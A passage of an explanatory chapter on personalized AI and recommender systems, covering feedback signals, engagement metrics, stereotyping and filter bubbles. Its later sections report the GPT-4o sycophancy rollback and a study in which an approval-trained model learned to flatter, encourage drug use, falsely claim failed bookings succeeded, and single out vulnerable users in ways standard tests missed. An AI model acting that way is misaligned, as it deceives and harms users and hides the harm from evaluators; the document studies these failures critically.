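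Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest change in either direction. Participants could also see which version had the text box, so some of the higher ratings may reflect the appeal of a new feature. The study gave requests a weight of 0.995, far more than past ratings, so the results don't show how a designer should balance the two. The participants were also film enthusiasts with at least ten ratings each, rather than new users.

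### Using a person's own writing

Some people have never rated anything but have written a great deal. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, use this text without collecting any preference labels from the user. The system works as follows:

1. A language model receives the request along with some of the user's past writing, or a summary of it.
2. It writes 64 candidate answers.
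3. A small ranking model scores each candidate, using the language model's internal representations of the request, the user's text and the answer.
4. The system returns the candidate with the highest score.

To train the ranking model, Ma, Zhang and Zhao scored candidates with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference text's wording a candidate reproduces in the same order. For headlines, paper titles and tweets, the reference was the text the user had written.

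By ROUGE-L, the best of the 64 candidates was much better than a typical one, but selecting with generic reward models captured at most 23% of the possible gain. The ranking model beat all four generic reward models on all nine datasets, although it had only 2.8 million parameters and they had seven or eight billion. On three datasets of written product and restaurant recommendations, it roughly matched the best of several methods that fit a set of numbers to each user's labelled comparisons. Group Preference Optimization did slightly better.

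When Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave each user another person's data, the ranking model's score changed by at most 0.0008, while its lead over the best generic reward model was 0.010 to 0.048. The competing methods were just as insensitive to the swap. By the swapped-profile test in the checklist above, the ranking model is not an individual model. It may have learned how people in each dataset generally write, which generic reward models were not trained to do. Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the candidates already reflect the user's profile, so the personalization happens before the ranking begins.

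Similarity to someone's writing is also an imperfect measure of what they want to read. A person who writes in fragments may prefer full explanations. The reference answers for the three question-answering datasets came from Personalized RewardBench, where a language model wrote them, so those scores measure similarity to what a model generated as a good answer for that user.

### When a thin profile leads to a bad guess

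A model that can estimate P(item | a) from a single fact about a user can also stereotype that user. Andre and colleagues gave small open models a list of 500 films, songs or colleges and asked for the best 20 for a user. They compared the list for a user with no description to the lists for users described only by an attribute such as gender or nationality. For Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, the average overlap implies that about 12 of the 20 colleges and about 17 of the 20 songs stayed the same.

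A changed list is not necessarily worse. They point out that a model that gave everyone the same list would show no bias on this measure but would not be personalizing at all. Some of the difference may come from random variation between runs. But they report gender and cultural stereotypes in the recommendations, and a college list that changes with gender could affect someone's career. Kusano and colleagues' results make guessing from demographics harder to defend, at least for films, where demographic facts were nearly useless for predicting what people chose.

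Conversations can mislead a model in the same way. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), language models inferred lasting facts about people from real conversations, and human annotators checked the inferences. Of 1,225 doubtful inferences, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. Another 16% mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as concluding that someone had five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter.

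Models also used too much of what they inferred. Annotators considered about 20% of the inferred facts relevant to a given request, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Some of these errors are easy to fix. In a small trial with 250 inferences, a classifier trained on the annotators' judgments flagged doubtful ones for the model to revise, and the share of inferences people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

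### Judging personalized answers

Personalized answers were often no better than generic ones, even when the models had accurate and relevant facts about the user. Zhang, Liu and August gave five models only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators then compared each personalized answer with a generic one and rated it no better in 54.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above neutral, and some open models did worse with personalization than without it.

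All the language models used as judges gave higher ratings than people did. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on human ratings reached about 0.3. Several open models gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's interests, while people showed almost no preference. These differences weaken the evidence from studies that used language models as judges, including most of the PReF results.

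The human ratings were noisy too, with a rank correlation of 0.325 between annotators. It would be wrong to conclude that 0.3 is therefore as good as any model could do, because averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise. If the annotators' errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

3 × 0.325 / (1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.59

and a perfect predictor of their shared opinion would have a correlation of about √0.59 = 0.77 with it. Current judges are well below that. A more basic problem is that the annotators were rating answers meant for other people. The person who asked might have judged differently, so neither the automated scores nor the human ones directly measure whether the answers suited their users.

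### When to ask

If a guess is unreliable, the system can ask instead. Whether it should depends on three quantities: the probability p that the default answer suits the user, the cost c if it doesn't, and the cost q of the interruption. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Asking costs q, assuming that the answer settles the matter. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × c > q

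Suppose the default suits 90% of users and a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If the assistant is choosing between bullet points and paragraphs, a wrong guess might cost $2, because the user can ask for a new version. The expected cost of guessing is 0.1 × $2 = $0.20, so the assistant should guess. If it is booking a seat that costs $20 to change, the expected cost is 0.1 × $20 = $2.00, so it should ask. Guessing and asking cost the same when a wrong guess costs $5.

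Under this rule, the system can skip the question if p is above 0.75 when c is $2, but it needs p above 0.975 when c is $20. An overconfident model will ask too rarely. If c is $20 and the model estimates p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9, it will put the expected cost of the wrong seat at $0.20 and book without asking. Lee and colleagues' uncertainty adjustment helps because it narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. A guess based only on age or nationality should get a low p.

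Two changes make the rule more realistic. If a question settles the matter only half the time, its expected benefit is halved, for example from $4 to $2. One answer may also serve many later requests. In the formatting example, a single use saves $0.20, but if the preference applies to the next ten summaries, asking once saves about $2.00, which is more than the 50-cent cost of asking. Repeated use can therefore justify a short questionnaire at sign-up, provided it covers preferences that will come up again and stay the same.

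### Choosing a good question

People often find it hard to say what they want in the abstract, so an assistant can show two answers and ask which is better. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) describes how to choose the pair. Like Barreto and colleagues, it represents a user by a set of weights, here on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, that add up to one. At first every set of weights is equally likely. The system then looks for a pair of answers that, based on the current probabilities, the user is about equally likely to choose between. Whichever answer the user picks, about half of the possible sets of weights become less likely. If users never made mistakes, five such questions would leave about 1/32 of the possibilities.

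Because users make mistakes, the method never rules out any weights completely. After each choice, it multiplies the probability of the weights that fit the choice by 1 − γ and the probability of the rest by γ, a number between 0 and 0.5, then rescales the results. With γ = 0.1, one careless choice makes the user's true weights nine times less likely relative to the weights that fit that choice, but later choices can restore their probability. Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true weights as the user answers more questions, which the ordinary method of updating does not guarantee.

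They tested the method on simulated users, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with their own way of choosing questions. Both tests measured how much a system learns from each question, but not the effort of answering. A real person may tire of comparisons or answer them carelessly, which raises q and makes each answer less informative.

The question that would reveal the most about a user's preferences may not help with the task at hand. Suppose an assistant is drafting a letter to a landlord and doesn't know how much the user values humour. Asking the user to compare two jokes would teach it a lot about them, but it would write the same letter either way. It would do better to ask whether the user wants to stay in the flat, since the answer would affect what the letter should say.

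## Choosing which feedback to learn from

Few people will answer many questions about what they want, so most of what a system learns about its users comes from records of what they do, such as what they click, how long they stay and which answers they rate. The designer has to choose which of these the system should learn to predict. Better estimation can't make up for a bad choice. If the system learns from viewing times and the user wishes they watched less, more data only make it better at predicting the wrong thing.

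### From star ratings to return visits

The earliest recommenders asked for ratings. GroupLens, a 1990s system for the Usenet discussion network, asked readers to score articles from 1 to 5 and predicted their scores for articles they hadn't read. *Human-centered recommender systems* (Konstan and Terveen, 2021) describes this period. Ratings were fairly consistent. When Hill and colleagues had people rate the same videos again six weeks later, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83. But rating takes effort, and readers can wait for other people to do it. The GroupLens team found that the time a person spent reading an article was a good substitute for a rating, and it required no extra effort from the reader.

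When recommenders became commercial products in the late 1990s, businesses wanted measures closer to sales. They used the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, and the conversion rate, the share that lead to a purchase. John Riedl, a pioneer of the field, criticized such measures with the example of a supermarket sign saying "buy bananas and bread." The sign would have a very high conversion rate because bananas and bread are among the most common purchases in American supermarkets, but almost all the shoppers would have made the same choice without it.

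According to YouTube's documents, in 2008 the platform ranked videos by popularity on a single page for everyone, and not many people watched them. It then built an individual model that learned from clicks. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains that clicks did not show whether viewers had found what they wanted. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several videos with promising titles and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match, and the model would count every click as a success.

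In March 2012 YouTube switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Business Insider reports that just as many people visited the site and that watch time rose. Later that year, YouTube began ranking search results by watch time too. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, the company reasoned that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier," and added that longer viewing would bring more revenue.

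YouTube said it changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to a statement reported by Fortune (2019). By 2021 it no longer treated all watch time as equal. The company's example is staying up late to watch random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people don't answer, so it trains a model on the answers it gets to predict the rest. Surveys can also miss false claims, since a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube also uses human evaluators' judgments of how authoritative a video is.

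The company's latest description is broader still. PPC Land, a marketing news site, covered a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described the goal as long-term value to the user. The company measures this by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered value. He said that no single metric indicates value well, and that the weight on each one varies by person, device and moment. For example, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may matter more on a phone, where it is easier to give. The interviewer also worked for YouTube and the company published no supporting data, so his account is a statement of intent and not evidence of how well the system works.

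| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | An opinion after use | Most users and most items |
| Click or purchase | Interest beforehand | Disappointment afterwards, and what people would have chosen anyway |
| Watch time | Whether people kept going | Regret, and waiting for something that never comes |
| Survey | A judgment about one item | Most items, and whether the content is true |
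| Return visits | Whether the service seems worth using | Which item made the difference |

### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform that wants to please its users can fail by relying on their behavior to learn what they want. It compares the platform to a host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

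Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, taking into account that it won't be fully in control once the visit begins. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
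- W is what the user could gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

For the first part of a visit, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. Then the reflective side loses interest, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives

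expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. In the table, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
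| Extremely moreish | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 (a visit would give −4) |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Very moreish content raises the visit from 10 items to 14 but cuts the benefit from 5 to 1. Content that stays interesting for longer also raises the visit to 14 items, but it raises the benefit to 7. A platform that logs only the length of visits can't tell the two apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, its charts will show steady growth until the user quits. Visits are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.83, the point where the benefit reaches zero.

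Moreish content is not always bad, because what grips people may also be worth more to them. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The benefit then peaks at 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and a visit lasts about 12 items. A platform that maximizes the length of visits will go past this peak to about 24 items, where the benefit is zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to the peak.

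Return visits are a better signal in this model because the reflective side decides whether to return. But they show only that the expected benefit is above zero. A user who gains 5 from each visit and one who gains 1 both come back, so retention gives little warning before a user stops coming back. Outside the model, people may also return out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues don't model how past use of something addictive changes a person's later enjoyment of it.

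The result also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, though some people would say that an evening of silly videos was exactly what they wanted. The model applies even when the platform isn't greedy. A browser plug-in that reordered a feed purely for the user's benefit, or an assistant that works for its principal, would make the same mistake if it had only behavior to learn from.

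### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people value what an engagement-based ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's personalized timeline would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

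The effects below are in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 means the average tweet in the engagement timeline scores higher than about 59% of tweets in the chronological one.

| Measure | Engagement timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
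| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People wanted the engagement timeline's tweets very slightly more than the chronological timeline's overall, but wanted its political tweets less. Yet in an earlier long-running Twitter experiment, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than those with a ranked one. The algorithm predicted behavior successfully, but that behavior was a weak indicator of what people would ask for.

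Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more tweets from their own side than before.

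This third timeline is also an unrealistically good case, because it used answers that people had already given, which a platform would have to predict. A platform would, however, have far more tweets to choose from than these twenty, half of which came from the engagement algorithm. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and the audit captured only one moment. It may understate the algorithm's effect. Authors learn to write what the algorithm rewards and people follow accounts it has shown them, so the chronological feed had probably absorbed some of its influence.

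### Signals other than engagement

Platforms have tried many alternatives, but most of the results are private. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles the available evidence from published and leaked documents and a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

Many platforms use quality scores, which rate an item the same for every viewer. A quality score is therefore a population model inside a personalized feed, and it can correct for clickbait that each user's own clicks would reward. Facebook removed some of these scores for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. YouTube found something similar when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down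 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group's. Experiments that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so in both cases they would have made quality scores look like a mistake.

Five of the seven platforms used surveys about single items. Facebook added predicted answers to the question of whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But predicted survey answers are weak, typically correlating at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Answers also depend heavily on wording. For example, people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Some platforms found that predicted survey answers were linked to long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues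 know of no clear public evidence for this.

Broader surveys are harder to use because feed changes barely affect the answers. When Facebook changed its ranking to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%. Effects on well-being or political polarization are usually below 0.05 standard deviations, too small for most experiments to detect.

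Settings and buttons give users direct control, but only a few percent use them. Meta found that 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when the numbers were visible by default, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Rare signals can still be valuable. Facebook users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but when the company used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict dislikes, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. More people may say what they want if they can write requests, as in the film feed that Carroll and colleagues tested, though workshop participants doubted that users who ignore buttons would write sentences.

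### The case for engagement

Engagement has remained the main signal for good reasons. Every visit produces engagement data, whereas surveys cover a small fraction of users and items. Politeness also distorts engagement less than ratings. Workshop participants complained that people rate almost everything four or five out of five, but few people watch a 40-minute video to be polite. When people state their preferences, they may also describe who they would like to be, as with the podcast subscribers mentioned earlier. Organized groups can fake clicks and likes, but they can also abuse surveys and reporting buttons.

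Engagement partly reflects how much users value a service. When Facebook and Instagram gave users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Other platforms reported lasting drops in both time spent and return visits, and people presumably return less often to a service they value less. These experiments somewhat overstate the benefit of ranking by engagement, because the normal feeds also used quality scores and other signals.

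Workshop participants generally found that engagement requiring effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, was a better sign of whether a user would stay than a quick tap. Engagement can also be a useful signal when nothing appeals to users' impulsive side. In that setting, Example 1 in the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that longer sessions mean happier users.

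Designers can therefore use a few careful answers to interpret a lot of behavior. YouTube does this with its survey predictions, and it also adjusts for the individual. If someone shares every video they watch, including ones they rate at one star, the system gives little weight to that person's shares. The earlier chapters on taste covered how people differ in what they like, but individual models can also account for differences in what their actions mean.

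### The thumbs-up that changed ChatGPT

Feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up button contributed to a well-documented failure in April 2025, although the button looks like a better signal than a click because users press it deliberately to say that they like an answer. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

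OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users, and that the weights on these signals shape the model's behavior. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and to how recent the training data were. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also says that memory makes flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it does so in general.

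OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. This resembles the short experiments on clickbait, which also measured the signal that had gone wrong. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

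A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so the distinction between stated and inferred preferences doesn't explain this case. The timing of feedback and what people know when they give it matter more. Someone who gets a warm reply about a bad business plan may give it a thumbs-up at once and learn months later that the plan was bad. The personalized reward models described earlier have the same weakness. They learn from choices people make just after reading two answers, so an accuracy of 65% or 70% measures how well they predict immediate approval.

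The faulty update was mostly a failure of a population model. Everyone received the same new default personality, and OpenAI notes that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The problem was also easy to notice because so many people saw the same behavior. OpenAI says it was clear by Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, that the model wasn't behaving as expected.

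### When training finds the vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what can happen when a system trained on approval can also tell users apart. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, talk with users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

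They used four kinds of conversation:

1. A user talks about a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and approves of encouragement.
2. A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
3. A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
4. A user asks a political question that reveals their own view.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions.

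Every simulated user in these experiments rewarded bad behavior, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic for conversations like those in the first group. They therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did so. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Suppose, for example, that the 2% approve of flattery 90% of the time and honest advice 30% of the time, while the other 98% approve of flattery 10% of the time and honest advice 70% of the time.

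| Behavior | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Flatters everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

In this case, approval pushes a population model toward honesty. An individual model gets slightly more approval by flattering the vulnerable group, and the extra 1.2 points would look like a modest success in an A/B test. If most users had liked flattery, the population model would have flattered everyone, which is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. A population model goes wrong when bad behavior raises average approval, whereas an individual model can go wrong for any person whose approval the behavior raises, however few such people there are. Similarly, a video service that estimates moreishness separately for each viewer could find the content that each one struggles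 to stop watching.

Individual modelling also hides the damage from standard tests. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxicity, because nothing in those tests would trigger the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

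The remedies helped only in part. Mixing in safety training, even when it made up three quarters of the data, improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce harm in the drug-use conversations. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data did more, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

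The users in these experiments were simulated, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted at their gullibility, although the results held without these hints. The models were also small by today's standards, though larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in real products. It is probably more relevant now, because assistants store much more about each user than they did in 2024. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when each user has their own version of a model, but they did not test this.

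### What developers gain from each signal

Williams and colleagues give three reasons for developers to train on user feedback: it is free, unlike paid annotation; it serves commercial goals, because satisfied users use the product more; and it could improve personalization. OpenAI's A/B tests already include usage patterns alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side comparisons.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a service's source of revenue affects which content it prefers. In the numerical case above, a service that earns money from advertising on each item would prefer very moreish content, because users view 14 items per visit instead of the 10 they view at the starting point. A service that charges a fee could charge at most 5 per visit at the starting point and 1 with very moreish content, because nobody would knowingly pay more than a visit is worth. Subscriptions therefore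 give a developer a stronger reason to care about benefit to users. They don't solve the measurement problem, since a subscription company that judges its product by the length of conversations can still make it worse for users without knowing it.

Advertising doesn't always reward the worst content. YouTube says that many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline videos, so it loses revenue when people watch them. An assistant that lies about booking a flight will also lose customers when they discover the lie. The commercial pressure to give good advice is weakest when users never learn that the advice was bad, or learn too late to connect the problem with the assistant.

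After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, add specific tests for flattery, and give more weight to hands-on testing. These are checks on a population model. To catch harm to a small group, a developer would also have to look at results for different kinds of users and inspect the conversations the model was trained on.

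A developer could also ask some users for a second opinion later, after they have taken the trip the assistant helped plan or received a reply to the letter it helped write. Few people would answer, and a good letter can still get a bad reply. But even a small sample would show which kinds of immediate approval people later take back, and the developer could give those less weight in training.

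## Checking whether the system narrows or changes the user

A system that learns from feedback also influences that feedback. A subscriber whose feed contains only war films can click only on war films, and the system will count those clicks as evidence of her taste. Over time this could narrow what she sees, and perhaps what she wants. When a system narrows what a person sees by selecting according to their past choices, the result is usually called a filter bubble. People use the term for at least four claims, and each needs its own test.

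| Claim | What a test has to measure |
|---|---|
| The system shows a narrower range | How varied the recommendations are over time |
| The user consumes a narrower range | How varied the user's choices are, compared with choices made without the system |
| The user's views change | Opinions or tastes before and after, in people with and without the system |
| Users become more alike | How much different users' choices overlap |

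Eli Pariser popularized the term in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and one got investment information while the other got news. His central claim is that personalization hides things from people, who don't know what they are missing. He expected people to read more narrowly and become more rigid in their opinions as a result. He also feared that users would become less alike, each living in a separate world with few facts in common.

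A recommender can widen each user's range while making users more alike. It would do both if it got Ann, who watches only westerns, and Joe, who watches only musicals, to watch the same mix of westerns, musicals and thrillers.

### What people see and what they choose

Nguyen (2014) describes an early test on the film-rating site MovieLens. The researchers used descriptive tags to measure how similar films were in content. They left out each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn about newcomers. They also left out ratings from the next three months, when people often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

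Nguyen, Hui and others found that recommendations became slightly narrower as people rated more films. Users' own viewing also narrowed, but less among people who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. This is some evidence against the idea that recommenders cause narrow viewing, but it is not conclusive, because users chose whether to follow recommendations. Curious people may be more willing to try a suggestion and may also watch more varied films.

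Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar use a simulation to offer an explanation in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. People don't know how much they will like a film they haven't seen, so they choose films similar to ones they have enjoyed, and their viewing narrows even without a recommender. Through recommendations, they learn about less similar films. In the simulation, recommendations widened each person's viewing but made different people's viewing more alike, as happened to Ann and Joe.

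Click logs don't record what people would have done without recommendations. According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), studies that only counted clicks attributed roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which is probably an overestimate.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to compare what people watched with what they would have seen by following recommendations. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included varying amounts of far-right news. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three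 followed recommendations, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's watch history. For the bot that always took the top suggestion, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so twenty would widen it by about 0.06, or three quarters of the standard deviation of 0.08.

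In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

This is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing partisan viewers to further extremes in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content. The bots also packed months of viewing into two or three days. The study treats the real person's path as that person's own preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have shaped it. Because bots have no opinions, the study also can't show whether recommendations change people's opinions.

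### Whether views change

During the 2020 US election, academic researchers and Meta directly tested whether feed algorithms affect users' opinions. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. The researchers found no significant change in political polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

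*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing mostly like-minded content changes users' political attitudes. Sources that shared a user's politics supplied most of what American users saw on Facebook. An experiment with 23,377 people cut that content by about a third for some of them. Those users saw more content from sources with opposing politics and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

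In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead made recommendations more slanted. They used a video site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, some participants got balanced suggestions and others got slanted ones. Even heavy slanting had only limited effects on opinions about policy.

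These results are evidence against the idea that a feed quickly changes people's politics, but they don't rule out slow effects. An experiment with 10,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 0.03 standard deviations for the difference between groups, or somewhat less if it adjusts for people's earlier answers. If a feed moved opinions by 0.02 standard deviations in three months, the experiment would probably find no statistically significant effect. It also couldn't show whether the shift would continue after the three months. If the shift continued at the same rate for five years, it would reach 0.4 standard deviations, which is a large change in a political attitude. If it faded as people saw other things, it would stay near 0.02.

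The Facebook experiments also began after participants had used ranked feeds for years, so they tested whether removing the feed reverses its effects. An opinion may persist after its cause is gone. Everyone else kept the normal feed, so politicians and publishers had the same reasons as before to write what the algorithm promotes. A few people may also have changed a lot without moving the average much. These studies therefore don't prove that feeds are harmless, but anyone who claims a large effect now needs evidence for it.

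### How a system confirms its first guess

Narrowing can happen even when every prediction the system tests is accurate. Suppose a news app shows Joe ten stories a day. Based on people like him, it first guesses that he will click on 50% of political stories and 40% of science stories. The guess about politics is right, but Joe would click on 80% of science stories. The app updates each guess by shrinkage, giving the original guess the weight of five observations. The table compares an app that always shows what it expects Joe to like most with one that reserves three of the ten places for the other subject.

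| | Shows only its best guess | Reserves three places |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: stories shown | 10 politics | 7 politics, 3 science |
| Round 1: average clicks | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| New estimate for politics | 50% | 50% |
| New estimate for science | 40% | 55% |
| Round 2: stories shown | 10 politics | 3 politics, 7 science |
| Round 2: average clicks | 5.0 | 7.1 |

The new estimate for science combines the original guess of 0.4, weighted as five stories, with Joe's average of 2.4 clicks on three stories: (5 × 0.4 + 2.4)/(5 + 3) = 0.55. The app without exploration gets no evidence about science. After two rounds its log contains only 20 political stories, so Joe appears to read only politics. In an offline test on that log, the app would predict Joe's clicks perfectly.

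If the first guess was right and Joe would click on only 30% of science stories, the three reserved places lose 0.6 clicks per round on average. Over two rounds, exploration therefore gains 3 clicks if the guess was wrong in this way and loses 1.2 if it was right, so it increases clicks on average if the chance of such a mistake is above about 29%. Over more rounds the threshold falls, because the app can explore less once it has learned the answer. Three stories are also a small sample, so even if the guess was wrong, about one time in ten Joe would click on at most one of them, and the app would lower its estimate for science instead of raising it.

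*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop for 100 users with fixed tastes. It compared systems that trained once with systems that retrained at every step on data their own recommendations had influenced. It measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people choose ten films each and share four, the score is 4/16 = 0.25. It compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

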